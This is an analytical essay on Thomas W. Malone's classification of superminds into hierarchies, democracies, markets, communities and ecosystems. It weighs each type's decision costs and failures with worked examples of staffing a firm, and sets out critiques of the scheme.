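# Thomas W. Malone's five types of superminds: hierarchies, democracies, markets, communities and ecosystems

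## What is a supermind, and why does Malone count five kinds?

Thomas W. Malone teaches management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he founded the Center for Collective Intelligence to study how groups of people and computers can act intelligently together. In his 2018 book *Superminds*, he sorted groups by how they reach decisions and named five kinds: hierarchies, democracies, markets, communities and ecosystems. The center's biography, *Thomas W. Malone*, also mentions a 1987 article in which he forecast electronic buying and selling, and his 2004 book *The Future of Work*, which has a shorter version of his list of group types.

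Malone defines a supermind as "a group of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent". Examples in the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Supermind Design Primer* (2021), a guide to designing such groups, include companies, the editors of Wikipedia and the whole US economy. The individuals need not be human. Malone told Guszcza and Schwartz (2019), in *Superminds*, an interview for the consultancy Deloitte, that a group of only computers could count, as could bees, ants or even bacteria. He calls the property that all these groups share "collective intelligence".

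### What the definition asks for

"Acting together" requires only that the members' actions connect, so two strangers who make coffee in different cities on the same morning are not a supermind. The members don't have to cooperate or want the same thing, according to 1Cademy's *"Acting Together" in the Definition of Superminds*, one of several notes on the book from a collaborative study site. Another of these notes, 1Cademy's *"Group" in the Definition of Superminds*, gives the example of pedestrians on a pavement, who briefly become a sort of supermind when they step around one another, mostly without thinking about it.

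The word "seem" in Malone's definition makes a supermind's intelligence depend on an observer. Malone treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but it is hard to locate a group's goals, so an observer has to supply them. As 1Cademy's *"Perception of Intelligence" in the Definition of Superminds* explains, the observer identifies the group, its members and their actions, then judges the group against goals that matter to the observer, whether or not any member shares them.

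Hardly any shopper or manufacturer in the US sets out to raise national output, but an economist can assign that goal to the US economy and judge how well the economy meets it. Another economist who cares more about how evenly income is distributed would assign a different goal and might find the same economy fairly stupid. Both judgments are consistent with the definition. A group that tries and fails can also qualify as a supermind, provided the observer can see what it seemed to be trying to do.

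Malone's definition is so wide that little human activity could fall outside it, which makes his claim that superminds have done almost everything humans ever accomplished less bold. Whether one group is smarter than another also depends on the goal used to judge them. Malone and his colleagues could compare groups in the laboratory because they chose the tasks, but nations and stock markets have no ready-made standard for scoring them. In the laboratory, the researchers gave groups a wide range of tasks and found a single statistical factor that predicts how well a group does across that range.

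### Five rules for deciding

Malone lists five cognitive processes that any intelligent system needs, whether it is a person, a computer or a group. The system has to create options for action and decide among them. It will do both better if it can sense the world around it and remember the past, and over time it can learn to do all of this better.

These five processes are separate from the five kinds of supermind, and the matching number is a coincidence. The kinds divide up only the first process, deciding, so two firms with identical chains of command are both hierarchies in Malone's scheme, even if one remembers every customer complaint and the other forgets them all. The slides that accompany *Superminds* (Malone, 2018) list the five kinds under the heading "Superminds for decision-making" and show the cognitive processes in a separate diagram. When Malone applied that diagram to corporate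 strategy, he matched each process with a different tool, such as linked online contests for creating proposals and large-scale data analysis for sensing what is going on.

In a hierarchy, the group delegates decisions to particular members. In a democracy, the members vote. In a market, the group's decision is the sum of all the agreements between individual buyers and sellers. In a community, the members reach an informal consensus based on shared norms and reputations. In an ecosystem, whoever has the most power gets what they want, and the fittest survive.

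Some of these words cover more than they do in ordinary speech. A chess club that votes on its annual dues is a democracy. A hierarchy can delegate to machines. In an interview for Asian Management Insights' *Superminds at Work*, Malone used Google's search engine as an example of hierarchy, because algorithms make all the operational decisions about what a user sees while people manage, train and maintain them. The market is the least obvious fit, because nobody decides how much bread a city will eat this week. Thousands of people each choose whether to buy bread, and Malone counts the total as the group's decision.

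### How the list grew

Malone's list went through at least two earlier versions, and the changes show which parts were hard to settle.

Malone organised his 2004 book, *The Future of Work*, around decentralisation, with one chapter on loosening hierarchies, one on democracy and two on markets. Spinuzzi's review, *Reading :: The Future of Work* (2006), describes a continuum from centralised hierarchies such as armies, through loose hierarchies and democracies, to markets. *Thomas Malone* (2004), a blogger's partial transcript of a conference talk, records some of the examples. At the power company AES, low-level employees could make large decisions without approval, but they had to ask for advice, and the bigger the decision, the higher up they had to ask. At Mondragon, a group of cooperatives in the Basque region of Spain, worker-members elected the equivalent of the board of directors. Malone's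 group had also worked through a scenario with Intel in which managers would trade the rights to future products on an internal market.

Five years later, Malone, Laubacher and Dellarocas (2009) used a different organising idea. In *Harnessing Crowds*, they collected 249 examples of collective intelligence on the web, broke each one into tasks, and asked what people were doing in each task, who did it, why, and how. They called each answer a "gene". The "who" could be a hierarchy, where someone in authority assigns the task, or a crowd, where anyone can take it up. A crowd could make a group decision, which binds everyone, or its members could make individual decisions, which can differ. A revised version of the article appeared the next year in MIT Sloan Management Review as *The Collective Intelligence Genome*.

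The table sets the 2018 kinds beside their nearest relatives in the earlier schemes.

| *Superminds* (2018) | *The Future of Work* (2004) | The "genome" (2009–2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Centralised and loose hierarchies | Hierarchy, as an answer to "who?" |
| Democracy | Democracies | Voting, a group decision |
| Market | Markets, outside and inside the firm | Markets, as individual decisions; prediction markets, as group decisions |
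| Community | No separate kind | Consensus, a group decision; social networks, as individual decisions |
| Ecosystem | None | None |

The classification of markets changed the most. In 2009 Malone and his co-authors reasonably put them under individual decisions, because one buyer's choice doesn't bind the next. By 2018 Malone was treating those separate choices together as one group decision. The facts about markets hadn't changed, but a market could count as a way for a supermind to decide only if the group made a decision.

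Malone's classification of Wikipedia also changed. In 2004 he discussed it among the loose hierarchies. In 2009 he and his co-authors treated editing and deletion separately. Editors settle the wording of an article by rough consensus, since a version survives only while everyone who cares is satisfied with it. Deletion combines voting and hierarchy: anyone can nominate an article, comment and vote, and then an administrator reads the comments and makes the final decision. In the later interviews, Wikipedia is the standard example of a community.

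Malone and colleagues acknowledged that building a classification like this involves a lot of choice. Theirs was the fourth major version they had built. They wanted categories that didn't overlap and left nothing out, and they tested them informally on MIT students, managers and researchers at professional meetings, and research assistants who used them to sort examples. They also wrote that other frameworks could be useful for other purposes. The five kinds of supermind are likewise best read as one useful classification among several possible ones.

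### Whole groups or single decisions?

Malone told Asian Management Insights that almost all the human groups we know of belong to one of the five categories. He then added that in most situations several of the kinds, sometimes all of them, are at work at once. These statements seem to conflict if each whole organisation is meant to fit only one category.

They can both be right if the labels belong to decisions. Threadless, a T-shirt company that Malone and his co-authors studied for the genome project, doesn't fit any one type of supermind well, but each of its decisions has a fairly clear label. Anyone could send a design to its weekly contest, and a community of more than 500,000 people rated the entries, which was a vote of sorts. The company's managers, acting as a hierarchy, then chose which of the top-rated designs to print and paid the winners prizes and royalties. Customers then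 chose whether to buy the shirts, so a market determined how many sold.

Malone often talks this way himself. He suggested to Guszcza and Schwartz that managers review a company's decisions and ask which a vote of well-informed employees would improve, and which, such as how much of each product to make, an internal market might handle better. He also pointed out that many company decisions already come from informal consensus, which people usually call culture.

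Sometimes, though, two rules could apply to the same decision. On the podcast of MIT CSAIL Alliances, the industry programme of MIT's computer science laboratory, Malone said that every real company contains a hierarchy, a kind of labour market and a set of communities, and that these sometimes conflict. For example, managers order a change that the staff, as a community, don't want to make. Neither delegation nor consensus can settle that dispute, because it is about which of them applies. Presumably the stronger side wins, which is the rule Malone assigns to ecosystems.

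So both of Malone's statements hold if the labels are read as decision rules. But the list then covers nearly everything mostly because its last entry, ecosystems, is a default category. Any outcome that nobody delegated, voted on, traded for or agreed to counts as decided by power.

A rival list divides the leftovers differently. The Choice, an interdisciplinary group of scholars who study institutions, also uses five pure types, and four of them match Malone's: market, hierarchy, democracy and community. The fifth is the algorithm, where each participant submits information once and a fixed rule produces the result, as in the system that assigns new doctors to hospital residencies. Malone could call that a hierarchy that delegates to a computer, as he does with Google. The group thinks the algorithm should be a separate type, and it has no ecosystem type. It also acknowledges that "impure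 types abound". Its model firm has a board that works as a democracy on top of a hierarchy, and it uses algorithms for staffing, internal prices for some resources, and informal agreement among employees for meeting rooms. Malone gave a keynote on his five forms at the group's 2019 conference, whose title included algorithms but not ecosystems.

### Do ecosystems belong on the list?

Malone told Asian Management Insights that the first four kinds of supermind all involve some degree of cooperation, while ecosystems run on the law of the jungle. The publicity text for his *Superminds* lists only those four, as Malone did on the podcast.

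Ecosystems count as superminds even without cooperation, because Malone's definition doesn't require it. Two countries in an arms race affect each other far more than the pedestrians do. The fifth kind is also useful in practice, because governments, corporations, voters and neighbourhoods struggle over who gets to decide, and without ecosystems the scheme would have no word for that struggle.

Ecosystems can count as a separate kind of supermind even though they contain the other kinds. Principus' *Thomas W. Malone*, a summary of the book on a Slovenian consultancy's site, describes them as the environment in which all the others interact, and adds that they make decisions too. Markets are also on the list, even though they contain firms, which are mostly hierarchies.

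The harder problem is that the other four rules are procedures a group can carry out to reach a decision, such as counting votes, asking the boss or looking at prices. The ecosystem rule, "whoever has the most power gets what they want," gives a group no steps to follow. Unless someone can measure power beforehand, the only way to learn who had the most is to see who got their way. A manager who lets two teams fight it out hasn't really adopted this rule, because the manager set the terms of the fight and can stop it.

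According to Principus, Malone argues that ecosystems of human superminds generally try, in the long run, to provide the greatest good for the greatest number. An observer can assign that goal, but survival of the fittest alone gives no reason to expect anyone to meet it. It seems cleaner to treat the other four types as procedures and "ecosystem" as a name for what happens where no shared procedure applies, though little of Malone's practical advice depends on this distinction.

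Geoff Mulgan, a British writer on government and social innovation, doubts that the procedures can be separated as neatly as any such list implies. In *Cognitive Economics*, an excerpt from his book *Big Mind*, he argues that almost all lasting examples of social coordination combine hierarchy, solidarity and individualism. These three roughly match Malone's hierarchies, communities and markets, but Mulgan has no separate category for voting.

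Mulgan mainly criticises the idea of self-organisation. He writes that open-source software, everyday markets and even a family camping trip look self-organising from a distance, but people designed the protocols or set the rules for trading. In a crisis, the networks that succeed tend to create temporary hierarchies to act faster. Wikipedia's administrators, who have the last word on deletions, fit his description well.

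Malone could accept nearly all of this, since he also says the kinds mix. Mulgan goes further and argues that a group that runs on one principle alone should rarely last. One could check this by looking for long-lived groups that use a single rule throughout, but Mulgan argues from examples and offers no count. If he is right, an organisation designed around only one of Malone's kinds probably won't last. It would be more useful for the designer to choose which rule should govern each decision, and who can change the rule when it stops working.

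## How does each kind reach a decision, and where does it fail?

A firm that needs to staff its projects could use any of Malone's five rules. In the design primer from the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, a human resources department can decide who works on what, which is a hierarchy, or an internal market can match employees to projects. The staff could also vote, settle the matter informally or fight over it, though these three extensions of the example are not Malone's. Suppose the firm has ten engineers and ten projects that each need one engineer.

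### Hierarchies

HR asks the engineers' managers for reports, draws up a plan and tells each engineer where to go. The engineers comply because the firm has authority over their work and can dismiss them if they refuse. Malone told MIT CSAIL Alliances that hierarchies are common partly because people can send problems up and get directions back down through only a few communication links. Here ten reports and ten instructions are enough. If every engineer had to discuss the plan with every other engineer, they would need 45 conversations.

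Hierarchies can also commit themselves to future actions in a way that democracies usually can't, according to Principus's account of Malone's view. HR might promise an engineer a place on next year's new product in return for a year of dull maintenance work. The engineer has some reason to believe it, since the same department will do next year's staffing. Managers break promises too, so the difference is one of degree. In his lecture slides *Internal markets*, Malone (2010) also warned that firms that decentralise may find it harder to decide quickly, manage risk and quality, exploit economies of scale and share knowledge.

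The main limit on a hierarchy is what the people at the top can understand. In *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019) argue that decisions about the whole hierarchy can't be more complex than those people can handle. They measure a system's complexity by the length of the description needed to specify its behaviour. A system with N possible behaviours has a complexity of log₂ N, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers needed to pick out one of them.

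A system can match ten possible actions to ten conditions in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1, or 3,628,800, ways. HR has the same number of staffing plans to choose from, and choosing one takes about 22 bits of information. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's starkest example is the command economy, which they say failed because no person or group could understand how to allocate a whole country's resources and labour.

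HR can find the best plan without comparing every possible one if an engineer's value on one project doesn't depend on who staffs the others. It needs only 100 scores, one for each possible pairing of engineer and project, and a standard algorithm can then find the plan with the highest total. Getting honest and accurate scores is harder, because engineers know things about their own skills and wishes that their managers don't. This method also stops working when the projects depend heavily on one another.

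Most hierarchies cope by delegating decisions to lower levels. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam suggest, as a rule of thumb, deciding independent matters separately and connected matters together. A firm can get this division wrong. Malone (2011) taught his students in *Course wrap-up* that a firm with separate engineering, marketing and manufacturing departments can build deep expertise in each, but decisions may pile up at the top and the departments may coordinate poorly. If a project needs both an engineer and a marketer, the lowest-ranking person with authority over both may be the chief executive. A mistake at that level affects more of the firm and takes longer to undo.

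### Democracies

The staff could instead vote on a list of staffing plans. Everyone then has to follow the winning plan, including the people who voted against it. *When is democratic voting desirable?* (Malone, 2011), a one-page guide for students, treats this as a reason to vote, because members can choose for themselves if they don't all need to follow the same decision. Staffing does need a shared decision, since two engineers can't both fill the same place.

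Malone also thought that people feel more committed to a decision if they had a chance to vote on it. This is compatible with his view that hierarchies are better at committing to future actions. For example, an engineer may work harder on a project she voted for, but next year's majority can still cancel it.

A democratic vote draws on more knowledge and perspectives than one manager has, and it ends when the votes are counted. But as Malone told MIT CSAIL Alliances, everybody has to learn the question and express an opinion, and somebody has to count the votes. Without computers this is slow and expensive, which is why most democratic governments hold votes only every few years.

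More voters help only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Malone's guide refers to the Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in the eighteenth century. Suppose there are two options, one of them correct, and each voter independently picks the correct one with probability p. A majority of three voters is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, so its probability of being right is

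p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time (0.216 for all three being right plus 0.432 for exactly two). With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three voters, and this falls to about 2% with 101. Adding voters therefore helps only when each one is more likely to be right than wrong.

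In Principus's plainer version of Malone's condition, the average voter needs both the knowledge and the motivation to vote wisely. The firm's engineers probably know better than HR which of their colleagues write good code, but they may know much less about which client is about to leave.

The theorem also requires the voters to judge independently. Malone warned that if people can see one another's votes, early votes and social pressure may sway the later voters. If the second of three voters always copies the first, those two always form a majority, so the group is right only 60% of the time. A secret ballot removes most of this problem.

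Voting can fail when voters want different things. Malone's guide lists gaming and sabotage as reasons not to use voting, and an engineer might well vote against the best plan because it gives her the dullest project. Even honest voters can fail to produce a clear winner, a problem Condorcet discovered. Suppose a staffing committee has three members, who rank plans A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every plan loses to another one. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner.

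The last concern Malone raises is limited time. Nobody at the firm can study all 3,628,800 plans, so somebody has to draw up a shortlist before the vote, and that person may have more influence than any voter.

### Markets

In an internal market, each project manager gets a budget and bids for engineers, who can accept or refuse. The ten separate agreements that result make up the firm's staffing plan. According to Principus, Malone stresses that market participants, unlike voters or subordinates, don't have to go along with any decision they didn't agree to, and that no individual sees the whole problem.

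In a market, prices carry enough of the information that nobody needs to see all of it. If three managers want the same database specialist, they bid up her price until two of them settle for someone else, and neither has to know why the third wanted her more. In Deloitte's podcast interview *Automation and Robots*, Malone said that buyers and sellers have different goals, yet their joint actions lead to intelligent allocations of resources. In his lecture slides, he adds that markets can use more people's minds at once than a centralised hierarchy can.

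Malone's slides also list two weaknesses. People have to communicate a lot to find partners, compare offers and negotiate. Also, some agreements that would be good overall aren't in the interest of the people who would have to make them. For example, the firm might gain if its best engineer spent a month training the others, but no project manager will pay for that if the trainees then work for someone else.

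An agreement can also suit both parties but hurt people who had no say in it. Economists call this an externality, which Corning (2019), in *The next major transition*, defines as "a cost for somebody else". His main examples are industrial pollution and climate warming. He complains that economists prefer to leave such costs out of their calculations, which is a little unfair, since economists have proposed taxes on pollution for about a century. In the firm, a manager might hire an engineer away from another team, which then misses its deadline.

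Malone gave a larger example to Asian Management Insights. Social media companies often design their filtering algorithms to increase advertising revenue, and some users become addicted to their news feeds. The companies and their advertisers both gain from the advertising deals, but the users aren't party to them.

Markets can also fail because buyers have unequal purchasing power, a problem that Malone's list of weaknesses leaves out. Suppose an engineer would be worth $50,000 to the firm on a maintenance project and $30,000 on a new product. The maintenance manager has only $20,000 to spend, while the new product's manager has $40,000 and can get her by bidding $21,000. The firm then loses $20,000 of value. Senior managers could prevent this by setting better budgets, but they would need to know what each project is worth, and the market was supposed to supply much of that information.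 In the wider economy, rich buyers can likewise get things they want on a whim by outbidding poor buyers who need them.

*Stable Matching on the Job?* (Cowgill, Davis and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on staffing, using data from a large organisation's internal talent market. It studied assignment by the firm's leaders and self-organised matching, assuming that workers can quit or slack off if they dislike where they end up. By the firm's preferred measure of quality, the assignments the firm would dictate were 33% more valuable than random ones within the same job categories. Assignments based on preferences were only 5% better than random, but workers ranked them about 38 percentiles higher on average. The preference-based assignments also helped workers gain new skills, while the firm's choices used expertise that people already had.

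The firm's plan was bound to do well on the firm's own measure, so the 33% is less impressive than it looks. Whether the plan is better depends on how much work the firm loses when unhappy employees leave or stop trying.

The study also provides more evidence about letting people choose than about prices. Columbia Business School's *A Better Way to Manage Internal Talent Markets* (2025) describes employees as bidding for projects, but the preference-based assignments came from a procedure called deferred acceptance. One side makes offers in order of preference, and the other side keeps its best offer so far and rejects the rest, until nobody has another offer to make. No money changes hands. Malone defines a market by agreements between buyers and sellers, so this is a borderline case, and the scholars at The Choice would probably call it an algorithm.

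### Communities

In a community, the engineers reach a decision informally, without orders, votes or bids. They talk in meetings and over lunch until everyone assumes that Maria will take the database project. She has a reputation for being good with databases, and the group's norm is to take turns with the interesting work. Nobody can order her to accept, but her colleagues would think less of her if she refused without a reason. In his lecture slides, Malone described a similar arrangement, called networks, in which people cooperate because they trade favours or because their culture expects it.

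A community can reach a decision with little effort if its members already know one another and share the same norms. They can use knowledge that nobody would put in a report to HR, such as which two engineers can't stand each other. They also need little supervision afterwards, since most of them already accept the result.

Newcomers do badly under this rule. Nobody suggests a new engineer for an important project because she has no reputation, so she has no chance to earn one. She may also find it hard to complain, because no one person made the decision. Shared norms can keep people out even when the group believes it is open to everyone. Free-software projects, for example, were founded on openness, but few women took part, and some of those who did reported harassment at the projects' conferences.

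Communities can also be slow to settle a dispute. If two engineers of equal standing both want the same project, the argument can go on until one of them gives up. Groups that can't wait that long often give somebody the final decision, as Wikipedia's editors do with administrators when they disagree about deleting an article.

That power can grow until administrators are nearly all-powerful and run an online community like a fiefdom. The media scholar Nathan Schneider calls this "implicit feudalism" in *Governable Spaces*. Members may see such a group as a community while they agree with the administrator, then discover that it is a hierarchy when they disagree. They can leave, but they usually can't take their reputations with them.

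### Ecosystems

In an ecosystem, the ten project managers take the engineers they want, and the stronger managers keep them. One manager might be strong because she is close to the chief executive, another because his product earns most of the firm's money. The losers put up with the result because they can't change it. This rule requires no prior agreement, so it can operate between groups that share no other rule, such as countries at war.

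Letting the strongest decide doesn't always produce chaos. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) built a simple model of an economy that runs on power and coercion. Everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and the stronger can take things from the weaker without a costly fight. The taking stops when nobody wants anything that is unclaimed or held by someone weaker. In the firm, the strongest manager takes her favourite engineer, the second strongest takes his favourite of the remaining nine, and so on.

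Piccione and Rubinstein showed that several standard results about competitive markets also hold in this jungle. One is efficiency in the economist's narrow sense, meaning nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The strongest manager already has her first choice. The second strongest can do better only by taking the strongest manager's engineer, the third only by taking an engineer from one of the first two, and so on down the ranking. The model was partly a criticism of economists who praise markets on these grounds, since the same praise would apply to the jungle.

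An outcome can be efficient in this sense and still waste a lot of value. Suppose the stronger of two managers would get 10 units of value from Ana and 9 from Ben, while the weaker would get 10 from Ana and only 1 from Ben. The stronger manager takes Ana and the weaker gets Ben, for a total of 11. If they swapped engineers, the total would be 19, but the stronger manager has no reason to agree, and neither engineer is consulted.

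The model also assumes that everyone knows the ranking in advance. Real managers often have to find it out by fighting, and they may hoard engineers they don't need in case a rival wants them. The textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory* gives a simpler example, where senior professors can claim their junior colleagues' offices and parking places. But the junior professor presumably gives up the office because the department respects seniority, which by Malone's definitions is a community norm or a hierarchical rule. The example would be an ecosystem only if the senior professor could take the office whatever the department thought.

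### Do ecosystems serve the greatest number?

According to Principus, Malone accepts that superminds and their members sometimes have different goals. He still claims that ecosystems of human superminds serve the greatest number in the long run, which is more hopeful than the phrase "law of the jungle" suggests.

A possible mechanism for this is that superminds need people to join them, work for them and buy from them, so the ones that treat people well should attract more support and outlast the others. For example, a firm that pays badly loses staff, and a country that people flee loses workers and taxes. Principus also mentions Robert Wright's book *Nonzero*, which describes a general tendency, though not a law, for humans to form ever larger groups that improve human welfare on balance.

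Competition favours whatever survives and spreads, and treating people well is only one way to do that. A state can survive by stopping its people from leaving, and a company can prosper by harming people who are neither its staff nor its customers. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam argue that if two armies have the same number of possible behaviours, the one that operates at a larger scale will probably win. That prediction doesn't depend on how the winners treat their own soldiers or the people they conquer. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, often in societies that competed successfully with their neighbours.

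Cooperation within a group isn't guaranteed either. In Heise's *Biology, Evolution and the Global Brain*, the writer Howard Bloom describes a view of evolution he opposes, in which individuals who give up resources to help others leave fewer descendants, so generosity declines with each generation. The usual reply is that generous groups can outcompete selfish ones, which may be right if selfish groups fail fast enough. But a group whose members are generous to one another can still be brutal to outsiders, so even this reply only partly explains how the greatest number would benefit.

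Corning (2023) agrees with Malone that cooperation has been the key to human success, but he thinks mass starvation and lethal conflict are very likely unless people create a more effective global society with collective self-governance. His forecast may be too gloomy, but it points to a weakness in any argument from competition. Competition improves things by trying many versions and discarding the ones that fail. There is only one planet, so if a war or a changed climate ruined it, no better-run planet could replace it.

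Malone's claim is also hard to test because he doesn't specify how long "the long run" is. A defender can explain away any century of suffering by saying that the long run hasn't arrived yet. People live longer and are richer on average than they were 200 years ago, which supports his claim. But laws, elections, trade and shared norms helped produce those gains, so the other four kinds deserve at least as much credit as ecosystems.

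## Which kind is best for which decision?

Malone compares the five kinds by how much time, communication and other resources a group uses to decide (the cost), how much good its decisions do, and how evenly its members share that good. The ratings below are his, as Principus summarises them. A low rating is good for cost but bad for everything else.

| Kind | Cost of deciding | Benefit of the decisions | Evenness of the benefit |
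|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Medium | High | Low |
| Democracy | High | High | Medium |
| Market | Medium, give or take | Medium, or slightly less | High |
| Community | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Ecosystem | Low | Low | Low |

No kind beats another on all three tests. Hierarchies and democracies both make very good decisions, for instance, but a hierarchy takes less time and effort to decide, and a democracy shares the gains more evenly. A group therefore has to decide how much each test matters to it before it can use the table to choose a kind.

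Some of the ratings are close calls. If markets had a plain "medium" for benefit, they would match communities on cost and benefit and beat them on evenness, so nobody would have a reason to choose a community based on these tests. The low cost rating for ecosystems is also doubtful. It fits Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle, where nobody has to fight, but two countries at war spend heavily on settling who gets what.

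### Markets and the governments behind them

According to Principus, very large groups with many decisions to make often decide with less effort through markets than through hierarchies, democracies or communities. If a million people voted on who should get which food, each of them would have to study a million shopping lists, whereas in a market each shopper studies only their own. A hierarchy could save voters this work, but its planners would have the same trouble as those in a command economy. In smaller groups, a hierarchy can take less effort than a market because nobody has to negotiate a price.

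Malone thinks markets still need governments, partly to resolve disputes that buyers and sellers can't settle themselves. Governments can also redistribute income and pay for research that would help everyone but no buyer would fund. Suppose a piece of research costs $2 million and is worth $10 to each of a million people. It would produce $10 million of benefit, but nobody would pay more than $10 for it.

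In Malone's account, hierarchical governments supervise markets on behalf of the whole community, because voting on every such matter would take too much time and effort. Markets can therefore make decisions with less time and effort partly because other kinds of supermind do some of the work.

### Counting the messages

Malone had worked on part of this comparison three decades before the book, in *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure and Its Use in Predicting Effects* (1986), which compared two types of hierarchy and two types of market by three costs. Production cost covers the capacity to do the work and the delay in finishing it. Coordination cost covers maintaining communication links and sending messages to assign tasks. Vulnerability cost is the expected loss when a worker or manager fails, before the organisation can adapt.

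He published a version the next year in the journal Management Science, as *Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets*. The model covers only hierarchies and markets, two of the five rows in the ratings table.

Suppose each of the firm's ten projects now produces about one small programming job a day, and any of the firm's ten engineers can do any job. In what Malone calls a product hierarchy, each project has its own engineer. The project's manager assigns the job and the engineer reports back when she finishes, so each job takes two messages.

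In a functional hierarchy, all ten engineers belong to one department. The executive office sends the job to the head of engineering, who chooses an engineer, and the report goes back the same way. That takes four messages. A centralised market also takes four, but the engineers are independent contractors, and a broker who knows which of them are free connects them with the project managers.

A decentralised market has no broker, so the project manager asks all ten engineers for bids, gets ten bids back, hires one engineer and receives one report, which takes 22 messages in total. With m engineers, the total is 2m + 2.

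| Form | Messages per job | Links to maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Product hierarchy | 2 | 10 |
| Functional hierarchy | 4 | 11 |
| Centralised market | 4 | 20 |
| Decentralised market | 22 | 100 |

If the firm doubles to 20 projects and 20 engineers, the decentralised market needs 42 messages per job and 400 links. The centralised market still needs four messages per job, with 40 links.

The product hierarchy is the cheapest to coordinate but the most expensive in production. An engineer who serves one project sits idle when it has no jobs and falls behind when it has several. In the other three forms, a free engineer can take the overflow. Malone used results from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to work out the difference. Let λ be the number of jobs per engineer per day, c the daily cost of enough capacity to do one job a day, and d the cost of leaving one job unfinished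 for a day. If the firm chooses its capacity well, the daily production cost per engineer is

2√(λcd) + λc with separate engineers, and 2√(λcd) with a large shared pool.

With one job a day, c = $100 and d = $400, that is $500 per engineer if they work separately and $400 if they share. Ten engineers cost $5,000 or about $4,000 a day. (The formula for sharing is exact only for a very large pool, but for ten engineers it is off by less than $15.)

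Sharing therefore saves the firm almost $1,000 a day. A decentralised market needs 200 more messages a day than the product hierarchy. If links are free, the market is worth having only when a message costs less than about $5, including the time to write and read it. A broker adds 20 messages a day, so it is worth having when a message costs less than about $50.

Ranking the forms by their vulnerability to failure gives a different order again. If an engineer in the product hierarchy falls ill, her project stops. If a broker or head of engineering falls ill, all ten projects are held up. A decentralised market is the least vulnerable form, because another engineer can take the job and nobody is essential to every project.

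Niman (1992), in *Note—Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets*, argued that vulnerability should also include the opportunities an organisation loses when its structure keeps it from adjusting to a changed market. That seems right, since a firm can run for years without a breakdown while making a product that fewer and fewer people want.

Malone checked his model against business history. In one sample of American firms, the share organised as functional hierarchies fell from about 60% to about 10% between 1950 and 1970, while product hierarchies rose from about 20% to about 75%. He suggested that production had grown more efficient much faster than coordination had, so firms switched to the form that needs less coordination. Earlier writers had attributed the switch to overloaded top executives. The figures fit both explanations, so they only weakly support the model.

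### Does the model agree with the ratings?

In the 1986 model, markets cost more to coordinate than hierarchies, and the cost of a decentralised market rises fastest as the organisation grows. The later claim that markets are often cheapest in very large groups seems to contradict this.

Part of the answer is that real buyers don't ask every seller for a bid. If each project manager asks three engineers, a job takes eight messages whether the market has ten engineers or ten million. But eight is still more than four, and Malone showed that a decentralised market needs more coordination than the other forms even if each buyer contacts only two sellers.

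The rest of the answer is probably the burden on the people at the top. Malone measured coordination costs by counting messages and links, and he assumed that deciding what to do was equally difficult in every form. In an appendix he added that when one manager makes all of an organisation's decisions, that manager's workload grows with the total number of tasks, and he guessed that this is why such organisations are rare. In an economy with millions of tasks a day, this workload could easily matter more than a few extra messages.

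The model also leaves out opportunism, which can make markets more expensive. If only one engineer understands the firm's old billing software, she can demand far more than the job would normally pay.

### How far to trust the ratings

Unlike a count of messages, a rating such as "medium" has no unit. The ratings are Malone's judgements, and Principus reports no measurements behind them. To test them, researchers would need similar groups to make the same decisions under different rules, then record the hours spent, the value of the results and who received that value. The study of staffing in a large firm's internal talent market came fairly close to such a test for two methods, and its result depended on whether the firm or the workers were judging.

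A single rating per kind also hides how much its performance depends on the task. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz showed this with a model that Athenarium's *Bureaucratic conniptions* summarises. Suppose two loan officers, judging independently, each approve 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs both approvals, so 64% of good projects and 9% of bad ones get through. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, a project that one officer rejects can go to the other, so 96% of good projects and 51% of bad ones get through.

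Suppose a good project earns $1 million and a bad one loses $1 million. With 80 good projects and 20 bad ones, the polyarchy makes $66.6 million and the hierarchy makes $49.4 million. With 20 good projects and 80 bad ones, the hierarchy makes $5.6 million and the polyarchy loses $21.6 million. The officers are equally skilled in both cases, so which system is better depends on the mix of projects. Sah and Stiglitz thought a market economy loosely resembles a polyarchy made up of hierarchies, since an inventor rejected by one firm can try another.

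Bednar and Page (2024), in *Institutions and Cultural Capacity*, argue that how well an institution works depends on its design, its task and the surrounding culture, including habits such as trust and following rules. In their example, a community that relies on informal norms may settle refugees well where people trust one another and share, but badly where they don't.

Bednar and Page also built a model in which each choice of institution changes the culture that later choices depend on. For example, if markets make people more self-interested and democracies need people who care about others, adding markets can weaken democracies. Choosing the best kind for each decision separately could therefore leave a society worse off overall. Bednar and Page don't claim to have measured this effect, but their model is a good reason not to treat the rows of Malone's table as independent.

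Better measurements still wouldn't settle how to weigh the total benefit against how evenly it is shared. Suppose one plan pays ten employees a total of $100,000 in bonuses, with $91,000 for one person and $1,000 for each of the others. Another plan pays each of the ten $8,000, or $80,000 in all. Someone who cares only about the total should choose the unequal plan, but many people would refuse to. The ratings can only make this moral disagreement easier to see.

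### The case for democracy

In *Cognitive Democracy* (2012), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that democracy solves complex social problems better than markets or hierarchies, an advantage that Malone's ratings don't give it. They had in mind problems such as climate change and financial regulation, where many people with different interests affect one another and nobody can easily predict what a new rule will do.

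Farrell and Shalizi picture the possible solutions as a landscape in which higher ground is better. A walker in fog who only ever goes uphill will stop at the top of the first hill, even if a mountain is nearby. People with different backgrounds notice different slopes, so a mixed group should find more of the good solutions. For this they rely on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which diverse groups did better than groups of more able people who thought alike. But powerful people may block a good solution that would leave them worse off, so Farrell and Shalizi also want power to be fairly equal.

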